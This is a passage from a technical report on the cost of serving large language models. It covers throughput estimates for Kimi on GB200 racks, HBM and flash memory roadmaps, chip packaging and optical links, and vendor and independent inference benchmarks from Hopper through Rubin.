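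A cache has to stay in memory to be reused. The cache for that conversation takes up 8.3 gigabytes, and a GB200 rack has room for about 1,550 caches of that size alongside the model's weights. While an agent waits for a program to finish, its cache either sits there unused or has to move to slower memory. SemiAnalysis includes such moves in its tests.

### What real systems achieve

Epoch AI's 111 test runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The ideal formulas overestimated speed by a factor of five on average, though by less in the runs with the highest throughput. To fit the results, Epoch AI lowered the formulas' arithmetic speed to 65% of peak and bandwidth to 30% of peak, and added 5 milliseconds to every decode step.

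These corrections lowered Epoch AI's estimate for the rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The lower figure is partly extrapolated, because the largest tests used far fewer chips than the rack's 72.

Some of the lost performance is recoverable. How To Scale Your Model reports that Nvidia's H100 and B200 usually reach 80–85% of their peak arithmetic rate, so going from 65% to 85% would increase arithmetic throughput by a factor of 1.3. The recoverable share of the lost bandwidth is less clear, because the 30% includes communication between chips.

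The 5 milliseconds matter most to users who want fast answers, because without speculative decoding this delay limits each user to 200 tokens a second. It includes the time lost to communication, launching programs on the chips and uneven use of the experts. If one chip holds a popular expert, the others have to wait for it. *FLINT* (2026), a study of memory for inference, found that this imbalance was the main cause of synchronisation delays in the systems it measured.

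Davies and his colleagues at Nvidia assumed that good hardware could synchronise a large group of chips in 1.5 microseconds, and that each layer would need three synchronisations. For Kimi's 61 layers, that comes to 0.27 milliseconds per step, about a twentieth of the fitted 5 milliseconds. Much of the fitted time therefore doesn't seem to be a hardware limit, although the assumed delay is optimistic for present racks and leaves out software.

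Removing all three kinds of loss would raise throughput on short requests from about 420,000 tokens a second to 820,000. The 420,000 is Epoch AI's 400,000 recomputed with the same minimum speed of 35 tokens a second for each user, but without speculative decoding. The agent's late request would gain more, about 4.4-fold, because it depends more on bandwidth. These gains are the most that better software and networking could achieve on the same chips.

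### Ten times the arithmetic, ten times the bandwidth

The corrected model can also estimate the effect of better hardware. The table gives tokens per second for one rack, with each user still getting at least 35 tokens per second. Memory capacity and the 5-millisecond delay are unchanged.

| Request | GB200 rack | 10 × arithmetic | 10 × bandwidth | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 8,000 new tokens in, 1,000 out | 420,000 | 420,000 | 440,000 | 3,200,000 |
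| Long and new: 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 7,500 | 28,000 | 7,500 | 75,000 |
| Agent: 234,900 cached, 1,600 new, 390 out | 15,000 | 15,000 | 42,000 | 122,000 |

For short requests, the rack's arithmetic and memory bandwidth are so well balanced that a tenfold increase in either one alone helps little, because the other becomes the limit. For long new inputs, tenfold arithmetic raises throughput 3.7-fold, while extra bandwidth makes no difference. The agent benefits only from bandwidth, and a tenfold increase raises its throughput 2.8-fold. A GB300 rack has faster arithmetic but the same bandwidth, so it would produce no more tokens for the agent.

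Even together, the two improvements yield less than a tenfold gain in two of the three cases, because the rack runs out of memory capacity for users' caches. With enough capacity, the gain would be at least tenfold in all three.

Davies and his co-authors reached a similar result with a different model. They found that quadrupling bandwidth makes answers from the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 about three times as fast, and that further increases help less and less because chips spend a growing share of their time synchronising. Arithmetic rarely limited decode speed in their study, though the exceptions included DeepSeek-V3 with large batches and short contexts.

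Speculative decoding moves the bottleneck from memory bandwidth to arithmetic. Under the same assumption of four tokens checked for every three kept, it raises the agent's throughput from 15,000 to about 42,000 tokens a second, almost exactly as much as tenfold bandwidth does. Using both still gives about 42,000, because either one is enough to make arithmetic the limit. The combined gain is therefore 2.8-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would predict nearly eightfold. Speculative decoding also makes arithmetic the limit for short requests, and a tenfold increase in arithmetic capacity then brings a 3.4-fold gain.

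The earlier budget for a GB300 rack came to $1.60 per chip-hour, or about $115 an hour for the rack. If a GB200 rack costs the same, these throughputs imply that a million output tokens cost roughly 8 cents with short requests, $2.10 for the agent and $4.30 with long new inputs, including input processing. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, charged $4.00 per million output tokens in May 2026. Epoch AI guesses that this was close to Moonshot's cost. If so, Moonshot's chips must have been much less productive than the cost model's best case for short requests, perhaps because they were older or had fewer users at once.

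A gain in tokens per rack is an equal gain in tokens per dollar only if the rack's price stays the same. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per unit of bandwidth rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by more than half. If tenfold bandwidth made the rack 50% more expensive to own, the agent's 2.8-fold gain would shrink to 1.9-fold per dollar.

In this cost model, even if arithmetic and memory transfers took no time, the delay at every step would still limit each user to 200 tokens a second, and the rack could still hold only about 40,800 short conversations or 1,550 of the agent's. Throughput would be about 20 times the present level for either kind of conversation, or about 60 times with speculative decoding. Making the large model's tokens a thousand times cheaper would also require much more memory capacity per dollar, shorter delays between chips,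 or both.

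## Roadmaps for memory, packaging and optical links

The cost of a fixed model's tokens depends on how much memory bandwidth and capacity a dollar buys. By 2026 memory makers had raised bandwidth quickly but done little to make capacity cheaper, and most methods that might do so were still in development. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, which does not sell memory, compared the options for improving decode. They recommended work on four, which did not include faster arithmetic: memory made from flash, processors close to memory, memory stacked directly on processors, and networks with shorter delays.

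### How HBM works

DRAM keeps each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The low-power DRAM chips in phones have 16 data connections each, while a die in an HBM stack has 256, according to Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024), in *The Memory Wall*. Makers stack 8, 12 or 16 of these dies on a base die, which handles communication with the processor. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through the dies and carry data and power. With so many connections, a stack can deliver a high bandwidth even if each connection is fairly slow:

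bandwidth per stack = number of connections × bits per second on each / 8

In April 2025 JEDEC, the industry's standards body, set HBM4 at 2,048 connections of up to 8 gigabits a second each, or about 2 terabytes a second in total, according to its announcement on Business Wire. The first six rows below follow Ma and Patterson's list of generations, and the last two are products makers were shipping in early 2026.

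| Memory | Year | Connections | Gigabits per second on each | Gigabytes per second per stack | Most dies | Largest stack (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 standard | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |
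| Micron's HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | over 11 | over 2,800 | 12 | 36 |
| Samsung's HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 11.7–13 | up to 3,300 | 12 | 36 |

Each generation of HBM before HBM4 kept the same number of connections and ran them faster. HBM4 doubled the number, and the makers also exceeded the speed set by the standard. Samsung (2026) announced its first commercial shipments in February, and Micron (2026) announced volume production in March. Samsung's top bandwidth figure, from IET's *Samsung starts mass shipping next gen AI memory chip*, requires 13 gigabits a second on every connection. At the regular speed of 11.7 gigabits a second, a stack delivers about 3 terabytes a second. SK hynix, the third large maker, reported over 10 gigabits a second per connection and a 40% gain in power efficiency, according to Verdict.

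The next generations are less certain. Samsung shipped 12-high samples of HBM4E in May 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Ships World’s First HBM4E 12-Layer Sample, Solidifies Memory Technology Leadership*. For HBM5, which the industry expects around 2029, Samsung has only a goal of twice the performance of HBM4E (Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E*).

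### Bandwidth has grown much faster than density

Processor designers have used both more stacks and faster ones. Nvidia's V100 had four stacks of HBM2, and Rubin has eight of HBM4. Based on the table's figures, with Micron's product for Rubin, bandwidth per GPU rose about 18-fold over the ten years between those two memory generations, doubling every 2.4 years. A Micron engineer gave a slightly faster rate at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, saying that HBM bandwidth doubles about every two years while computing speed triples (Fireside Alpha (2026), in *Hot Chips ‘26*).

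Capacity has grown more slowly. Micron's HBM4 has 2.3 times the bandwidth of its HBM3E, according to Evertiq's *Micron begins volume shipment of HBM4 36GB 12H* (2026), but each die still holds 3 gigabytes, a capacity HBM3E dies had already reached. A taller stack holds more only because it contains more dies, which the buyer has to pay for. In August 2026, customers were still testing a 16-high, 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack from SK hynix.

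The underlying problem is that DRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. At its fastest, DRAM density doubled every 18 months, or about 100-fold a decade. Patel, Koch and Tanj found that it only doubled in the decade to 2024. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take a century. Ma and Patterson measure the slowdown by the capacity of a single die. Dies of 8 gigabits appeared in 2014, and the next fourfold increase will take more than ten years, compared with three to six in the past.

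A DRAM capacitor is about 1,000 nanometres tall but only tens of nanometres wide, and when full it holds about 40,000 electrons. To read it, the chip lets the charge spread along a wire, which weakens the signal about fivefold, and an amplifier at the end of the wire has to detect what is left. A smaller capacitor would hold less charge, so the signal would be even fainter. The amplifiers also become less reliable as they shrink.

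HBM also cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DDR5 in 2024, partly because the TSVs take up room. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), one SK hynix DDR4 chip holds 85% more bits per square millimetre than the company's HBM3. From 2023 to 2025, HBM's price per gigabyte and price per unit of bandwidth both rose 35%, while DDR4's price per gigabyte fell. Ma and Patterson expect HBM and DDR4 prices to keep diverging after the memory shortage of 2026 ends.

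This limits how cheap an accelerator can become. Patel, Koch and Tanj estimated that HBM accounted for at least 60% of the manufacturing cost of a Blackwell chip. If the rest of the chip cost nothing and the memory cost the same, production would become at most 1.7 times cheaper. Bandwidth is more likely than capacity to get cheaper, because HBM4 is faster with the same number of DRAM dies and a more complex base die. Micron's customers will get more bandwidth per dollar unless a 12-high HBM4 stack costs more than 2.3 times as much as its predecessor.

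### Three-dimensional DRAM and high-bandwidth flash

Ordinary DRAM can still become somewhat denser. The present cell has an area of 6F², where F is the width of the smallest feature. A cell with an upright transistor would take up only 4F², so up to 1.5 times as many would fit in the same space, though the circuits around the cells would reduce the gain. The Chinese maker CXMT demonstrated such a memory in late 2023. A single-bit cell in a flat layout can't be smaller than 4F², so any further gain would have to come from smaller features or more layers.

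Three-dimensional DRAM would add layers of cells within one die. HBM stacks finished single-layer dies, so every extra layer requires another die. If factories could make many layers in the same processing steps, as they already do for flash, the cost per gigabyte could start falling quickly again. 3D DRAM is the most direct answer to the density problem, but it was still in development in late 2026. Samsung's plans for HBM5 rely on 1d, a further version of its conventional DRAM process, which it hopes to mass-produce from late 2027 (Wccftech's *Samsung Begins HBM4 Memory Mass Production With Up To 13 Gbps Speeds*). Accelerators are therefore unlikely to use 3D DRAM before the 2030s.

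High-bandwidth flash is closer. Flash is the memory in solid-state drives, and its capacity still doubles every three years. Sandisk proposed stacking flash dies as HBM stacks DRAM, and SK hynix later joined the work. Ma and Patterson give rough figures for one stack of each:

| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Power | under 80 W | 40 W |
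| Delay before data arrives | thousands of nanoseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Tolerance of repeated writing | low | high |

One flash stack could hold all 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6's weights, which would otherwise need 11 of the HBM stacks. But reading them from a single flash stack would take 0.3 seconds for every decode step, which is far too slow for most users. If the weights were split across 72 flash stacks, one beside each chip in a rack, reading them would take about 4 milliseconds.

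That would help less with Kimi than the tenfold capacity suggests. Kimi's weights occupy under 4% of the HBM in a GB200 rack, and most of the rest is available for users' KV caches. Repeated writing wears out flash, and Ma and Patterson consider flash unsuitable for caches that change with every query. It suits weights and reference material that many users share, such as a large code base. The savings would be greatest for much larger models, or for operators who want to run a big model on a few chips.

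By August 2026, SK hynix and Sandisk had a joint specification for high bandwidth flash. Researchers were still studying how to use this memory, in designs such as *FLINT* and in the paper *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* (2026).

### Packaging, from side by side to stacked

More than 1,000 wires run between a processor and one HBM3E stack, too many for a circuit board. Makers therefore mount both on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. The stacks have to sit right beside the processor to keep the wires short, and they fit along only two of its edges because the other two carry connections to the outside. This limits how many stacks a processor can have.

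Advanced packaging also lets designers divide a processor into chiplets, smaller dies that work together as one chip. Manufacturers can test each die before assembly and use different processes for different dies. Among chips already on the market, the B200 places its two dies side by side, while AMD's MI300 stacks its computing dies on top of dies that handle communication and mounts the stack on an interposer beside the HBM.

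Stacking memory on the processor would remove the limit at the edges, because connections could cover the whole surface. AMD already sells processors with a layer of SRAM on top, and Samsung has announced a package, SAINT-D, for stacking DRAM. Ma and Patterson describe the easier step of putting some of the arithmetic into HBM's base die. Bandwidth would stay the same, but the shorter path would cut power two- to threefold. Samsung already makes its HBM4 base die with a 4-nanometre logic process, so the die could hold fast circuits.

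Putting processors inside the DRAM dies would bring data even closer, and Ma and Patterson credit this with 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt. They still prefer processors on separate dies nearby, which offer 2 to 5 times, because software for processors inside the DRAM would have to split a model into pieces of at most 64 megabytes, one for each small block of memory. Kimi's weights would need nearly 8,000 such pieces, compared with 16 pieces of 32 gigabytes for processors on separate dies.

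Most stacks still use microbumps, tiny balls of solder, to join their dies. Hybrid bonding uses no solder. A factory polishes two surfaces almost perfectly flat, presses them together, and heats them until their copper pads expand and join. The pads can sit much closer together than solder balls. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) gives about 14,000 signals per square millimetre for hybrid bonding, compared with 1,500 for stacking through TSVs.

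| Method | Spacing of connections | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix's solder bumps in HBM | 30 micrometres | in production |
| Intel, server processor | 9 micrometres | shipping |
| TSMC, logic dies | 6 micrometres | in production |
| TSMC, next step | 4.5 micrometres | planned by 2029 |
| CEA-Leti, single dies on a wafer | 1 micrometre | laboratory |
| Imec and EV Group, two whole wafers | 0.2 micrometres | laboratory |

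The number of connections per area grows with the inverse square of the spacing between them, so TSMC's next step would fit about 1.8 times as many in the same area. The laboratory record for bonding whole wafers is harder to use for AI chips because the process joins good dies to bad ones. Placing dies one at a time lets a factory discard the bad ones first.

### What moving a bit costs

The energy per bit is power divided by bandwidth, using figures from Ma and Patterson's rough comparison of memory types. The last row is a projection by Patel, Koch and Tanj for modern short links, and excludes the energy used to read the memory cell.

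| Path | Picojoules per bit |
|---|---|
| DDR5 module outside the package | 29 |
| LPDDR5 module outside the package | 7 |
| HBM4 on an interposer | 3 |
| HBM with arithmetic in its base die | 1–1.5 |
| Short link between dies, or vertical wires in a stack | about 0.25 |

In HBM, the interface uses about 95% of the energy of a read, and the memory cells use the other 5%. Read energy could therefore fall tenfold without a new kind of cell, but the interface would have to be much more efficient.

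At 3 picojoules a bit, a rack reading 576 terabytes a second uses about 14 kilowatts for memory traffic. Cutting the energy per bit tenfold would save 12.4 kilowatts, or about $1 of the rack's roughly $115 hourly cost.

The benefit is much larger if the designer uses the saved energy for more bandwidth. At 3 picojoules a bit, ten times the bandwidth would take 138 kilowatts, almost as much as a GB300 rack and its surrounding equipment use in total. If better packaging cut that to 0.3 picojoules, it would take the same 14 kilowatts as before. In the earlier cost model, ten times the bandwidth produced 2.8 times as many tokens for a coding agent and hardly any more for short requests.

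### Yield, height and heat

A stack fails if any of its layers fails. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of 8-high stacks work, compared with 89% of 12-high stacks and 85% of 16-high stacks. At 97% per bond, only 61% of 16-high stacks work, and each failure wastes many good dies. Real yields are lower than these figures because small misalignments that are harmless in a short stack add up in a tall one.

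Hybrid bonding makes each step harder, because the polished surface can vary by only about 0.2 nanometres and one particle smaller than a micrometre can keep many pads apart. Yield is therefore a much bigger risk than the price of the bonding machines, which don't seem to be the main cost. SK hynix reportedly paid about $15 million for its first production system, and machines of this type place around 1,600 dies an hour. If it ran without stops or failures, one machine could bond 100 stacks an hour, each 16 dies high, which is enough for about 110,000 Rubin-class GPUs a year. Even if its price were spread over only one year's output, it would add about $140 per GPU.

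Makers have postponed hybrid bonding because solder still works. A stack can't be taller than the processor beside it, since both have to touch the same cooling plate. JEDEC raised the height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard wafer, which left room for 16 soldered dies, each about 50 micrometres thick. For 20-high stacks, the industry is discussing a limit of 825 to 900 micrometres, which would delay hybrid bonding again.

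SK hynix has validated a 12-high hybrid-bonded stack and is still improving its yield, according to Kim in the Korean news report *HBM '하이브리드 본딩' 전환 가속…삼성·SK하닉·장비사 동시 베팅*. Samsung wants to use hybrid bonding in part of its HBM4E. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research expects full-scale use with HBM5 around 2029 or 2030. Chiang (2026) warns in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* that cost and process control could delay it until after HBM5 launches.

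Heat is the other limit on stack height. By SK hynix's figures, the thermal burden has grown 2.2-fold over the HBM generations, and as dies get thinner, oxide, which conducts heat poorly, makes up more of the stack. Hybrid bonding would cut the thermal resistance of a 20-high stack by about 35%. SK hynix and Samsung are also developing blocks to carry heat away, but neither expects to mass-produce them before 2028.

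This problem is worse when memory is stacked on top of a processor. An HBM4 stack gives off about 40 watts, while a Blackwell chip draws more than a kilowatt. The processor's heat has to pass through the memory to reach the cooler, and DRAM loses its charge faster when hot. Putting the processor on top solves that, but its power then has to come up through the memory. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* predicts that this arrangement will arrive later because it depends on new ways of delivering power from the back of the chip.

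Ma and Patterson suggest running the stacked processor slowly and at low voltage. That could work well for a chip that does only decode, but an operator would need other chips for training and prefill. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) relies on dense stacking for much of a hoped-for thousandfold gain in efficiency, but lists heat, power delivery, yield and cost per bit among the unsolved problems with stacking.

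### Why supply was tight in 2025

An accelerator maker needs processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and room on a packaging line, and a shortage of any of them delays the finished product. HBM production was hard to expand in 2025 because ordinary DRAM factories lacked the tools to make through-silicon vias, which Patel, Xie and Bennett called the main bottleneck in converting those factories to HBM. Conversion also reduced the total supply of memory, since HBM needs nearly twice as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. Samsung's poor yields reduced supply further.

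The supply chain also depended on very few companies. In April 2025 Hanmi, which had made nearly all the machines that bonded HBM dies, withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's factories after a dispute over a rival's order. Without them, SK hynix, Nvidia's main HBM supplier, might have had to stop shipping its best memory within weeks or months. SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

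New packaging plants take years to build. TSMC planned to begin output at its largest packaging site in 2026. Micron's $7 billion plant in Singapore is due around 2027, and SK hynix's $3.87 billion plant in Indiana in 2028. Until enough of this capacity opens, products with better designs may be scarce and expensive.

### Larger groups of chips and optical links

Chips joined by fast links can share one copy of a model, so each chip reads fewer weights per step. If an operator links eight GB200 racks that serve 500 users each, output per rack rises from 443,000 to 820,000 tokens a second in the ideal version of the earlier cost model for Kimi. With the measured losses and an unchanged delay of 5 milliseconds per step, output rises only about 1.4-fold, because the delay takes up most of each step.

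Because chips exchange many small messages during inference, Ma and Patterson prioritize low latency over high bandwidth in inference networks. They suggest layouts that send messages through fewer switches, and switches that combine results along the way.

Copper can carry signals within a rack, but faster signals can't travel as far through it, and each connection is now going from 224 to 448 gigabits a second. Longer links use light. In most data centres, a plug-in module at the edge of the equipment converts electrical signals to optical ones, so the signal first crosses the circuit board electrically. Co-packaged optics moves the converter into the same package as the switch or processor.

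McKinsey reports that companies in the industry estimate this cuts the energy per bit by 50 to 65% compared with plug-in modules. The direct saving is small, at most about 6.5% of a rack's cost even if optical links used all of the rack's electricity. The stronger reason to adopt the technology is that the smaller converters let a switch serve more connections, so a large group needs fewer layers of switches and messages arrive sooner.

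Broadcom has tested prototypes for links within a group of chips. Nvidia has put co-packaged optics on its roadmap and invested about $2 billion in each of two suppliers, Lumentum and Coherent. But for now, most large cloud companies are installing a simpler kind of plug-in module, which saves some of the energy and is easier to replace when it fails.

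## Benchmarks of running systems: what each chip generation delivered

Benchmarks run a fixed model on real chips to measure how much cheaper new hardware makes each token, which specifications and roadmaps can only suggest. The measured gains are much larger than those implied by chip prices. Published gains range from 4 to 100 times for Nvidia's move from Hopper to Blackwell, and from about 2 to 35 times for Blackwell to Rubin. Much of this spread comes from differences in how fast the system has to serve each user.

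### How an inference benchmark works

A tester picks a model and a set of requests, then runs them on a system while increasing the number of simultaneous users. At each load, the tester records the interactivity (the tokens per second each user receives), the wait for the first token, and the total throughput. The usual scores are throughput per chip, per megawatt, and per dollar of hourly cost.

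Results differ widely even on a single system. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* gives these figures for a GB300 rack with inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 1,000:

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 10,203 | 0.06 |
| 103 | 1,685 | 0.38 |
| 143 | 731 | 0.88 |

Answers that arrive 2.3 times as fast cost almost 15 times as much per token. Rubin shows the same pattern in MLPerf, a set of tests organised by the industry consortium MLCommons. With 1,536 requests at once, a Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 per user, and a tenth of the requests waited more than nine seconds for their first token. With five requests at once, the same kind of system produced 804 tokens a second, but each user got 161, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable.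 Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

### Why the promised speed changes the ratio between two chips

A simplified decode step shows why. Suppose each step takes a fixed time a, for reading the weights and for delays between chips, plus a time b for each user. With B users, each one receives s = 1 / (a + bB) tokens a second. The whole system then produces

throughput = B × s = (1 − a × s) / b

Throughput falls to zero as s approaches 1/a, the highest speed the system can offer any user. In a hypothetical example, an old chip has a fixed time of 10 milliseconds, and a new one has a fixed time of 5 milliseconds and a third of the old chip's time per user.

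| Promised tokens per second | New chip's throughput compared with the old chip's |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 3 times |
| 50 | 4.5 times |
| 90 | 16.5 times |
| 99 | about 150 times |

Every row compares the same two chips. At 100 tokens a second, the old chip can't serve anyone, so the ratio has no upper limit. A company that advertises a gain of "up to" some factor can pick the speed at which the gap is widest.

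The speed promised to each user can change which system is cheaper. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in servers of eight (the B200) and in racks of 72 (the GB200). *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that at 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in the rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a chip in the server. At 130 tokens a second, the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token, because the few users it could serve at that speed would fit on eight chips. At 200 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro at $5.92 per million tokens on a GB200 rack and $1.41 on a server of eight B300s.

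The GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster than the GB200. In MLPerf results from NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, it produces 1.2 to 1.3 times as many tokens per chip on three language models. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports a ratio of up to 2.83 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models differ, but a ratio well above any difference in the chips' specifications suggests that the chips were compared at a favourable speed, that the software was better, or that the older chip was short of memory.

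### InferenceX and AgentX

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that it repeats as inference software changes. The February 2026 version used close to 1,000 chips and fixed-length requests. The GB300 reached up to 65 times the H100's performance when both ran in 8 bits, and up to 100 times when the GB300 ran in 4 bits and the H100 in 8.

Fixed-length requests leave out most of what makes agents expensive, so in August SemiAnalysis added AgentX, the test based on real coding sessions. The company recorded more than 8,000 sessions of its own staff using coding agents and published 393 of them (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). Contexts in these sessions reach a million tokens. To protect privacy, SemiAnalysis replaced the text with coded blocks of 64 tokens. Identical blocks have identical codes, so a system can reuse its KV cache as it could in the original session.

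A replay program fills the blocks with synthetic code and sends the requests in their original order. It waits as long as the agent's tools originally took (a median of 3.84 seconds). It also starts the subagents, helpers that the main agent launches for part of a task, which appear in 44% of the sessions. Synthetic text could make the draft model used in speculative decoding guess unusually well or badly, so SemiAnalysis fixes its success rate at a level measured on another set of coding tasks. Each run lasts an hour after a warm-up, and the full set of tests occupies over 1,000 chips that draw about 2 megawatts.

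SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists the cost for a large cloud company at 50 tokens a second per user. The B200 column below is calculated from the percentage differences in that list. The list has no results for Hopper or Rubin.

| Model | B200 | B300 | GB200 rack | AMD MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.007 | $0.008 | – | $0.011 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.074 | $0.103 | $0.061 | $0.045 |
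| GLM 5.2 and 5.3 | $0.035 | $0.018 | – | $0.023 |
| Qwen3.5 | $0.019 | $0.006 | $0.006 | $0.008 |

These prices are in dollars per million tokens, and they are so low that they make sense only if the count includes tokens the model rereads from its cache. In the DeepSeek runs, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, or about 213 input tokens for each output token. At $0.008 per million tokens of either kind, a million output tokens cost roughly $1.70, including the input tokens that go with them. That is fairly close to the $2.10 that the earlier cost model gave for an agent on Kimi K2.6.

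Running Qwen3.5 costs a third as much on the B300 as on the B200, but running Kimi K3 costs 40% more. The hardware can't explain both results. The Qwen3.5 test used 8-bit precision on the B200 and 4-bit on the B300, which favours the B300. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, where both chips used 4-bit precision, the costs are within 10% of each other.

### From Hopper to Blackwell

The AgentX article reports that the B300 delivers 12 times the H100's performance per dollar on one model, Qwen3.5, with the B300 running at 4-bit precision. If that ratio holds at 50 tokens a second, a million tokens on an H100 would cost about 7 cents. Epoch AI's price study reports that the closely related GB300 has only 2.3 times the H100's bit-weighted peak performance per dollar.

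Memory capacity probably accounts for much of the difference. According to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, the H100 has no 4-bit mode, and a server of eight has 640 gigabytes of HBM. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters, so storing them at 8 bits each leaves about 240 gigabytes for users' caches. Eight B300s have 2,160 gigabytes, and the 4-bit weights take up only about 200, which leaves about 1,960. That is room for eight times as many conversations, although the B300 has only 3.4 times as much memory per chip. If a B300 costs 1.6 times as much as an H100, as their purchase prices suggest, cache space per dollar grows about fivefold. Faster arithmetic, faster memory and newer software would have to account for the rest.

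Nvidia reports larger gains. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) relays Nvidia's claim that the GB300 delivers up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt and cuts the cost per token by a factor of up to 35. The 35-fold reduction applies at low latency, where each user gets fast answers and Hopper can serve few people at once. For the GB200, Nvidia cites an analysis by the research firm Signal65 that found a tenfold cost reduction.

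The measured gain also depends on the model. Nvidia reports that the GB300 delivers 80 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt on the very large Kimi K3, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, Blackwell'e fark attı*. But Quilici and colleagues note that neither Nvidia nor the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used inference program, had concentrated on tuning Hopper for that model. Tech Edition (2025) reported that a B200 produced only four times as many tokens as an H200 on the much smaller Llama 3.3 70B.

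AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a system can support at a speed set in advance. It replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns, with inputs of 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, and doubles the number of agents until the system misses its target. It then searches between the last success and the first failure for the largest number that meets the target. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second per agent, each with a limit on the wait for the first token.

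Nvidia summarises the result as up to 20 times more agents per megawatt for the GB300 than for the H200. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives the underlying numbers:

| | GB300 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |

Dividing one row by the other gives about 0.94 kilowatts for each GB300. Artificial Analysis counts only the power of the GPU and its memory, while the earlier rack budget of 2.1 kilowatts per chip includes the surrounding equipment. At 2.1 kilowatts per chip, a megawatt would support about 27,000 agents.

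The comparison also favours the newer GB300 because Nvidia tuned that set-up itself, while Artificial Analysis built the one for the H200. Artificial Analysis warns in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) that the H200 may therefore have more room for improvement.

### From Blackwell to Rubin

Before Rubin shipped, Nvidia promised up to ten times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt on mixture-of-experts models. In August 2026 it raised the claim to as much as 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, with token costs 35 times lower (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). Nvidia measured these gains itself using the AgentX sessions. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* adds that the tests ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results.

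The two maxima probably occur at different speeds. If they occurred at the same speed, a megawatt of Rubin would have to cost about 14% less to own than a megawatt of GB300s.

Results under MLPerf's rules are mostly much lower. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (electrikman.ru, 2026) reported that Nvidia's preview entry for Rubin in September reached up to 2.5 times the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 and up to 3.7 times on Qwen3-VL, a model that also handles images. In November, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported a more than tenfold gain in agentic throughput per watt on MLPerf Endpoints, a new test that covers a range of loads.

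MLPerf publishes the method and the entries, but chipmakers choose and tune the set-ups. SemiAnalysis had planned to test Rubin itself. It said it had not independently verified an earlier set of Rubin figures from the cloud company CoreWeave.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI instead calculated what each chip should be able to do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch's Inference Performance Index in November. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

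By this measure, a GB300 equals eight H200s and a Rubin chip equals about 2.2 GB300s, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). If an H200 costs at least as much as an H100, the step to the GB300 raised agent capacity per dollar at least about fivefold. The index measures potential capacity and does not account for software maturity. When Epoch AI checked it against real runs of Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput.

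Epoch AI then applied the index to all the AI chips sold to date in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. This is the source of the growth figures mentioned earlier, 4.6-fold for agentic capacity and 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic, which cover the year to the second quarter of 2026. Dividing one by the other gives

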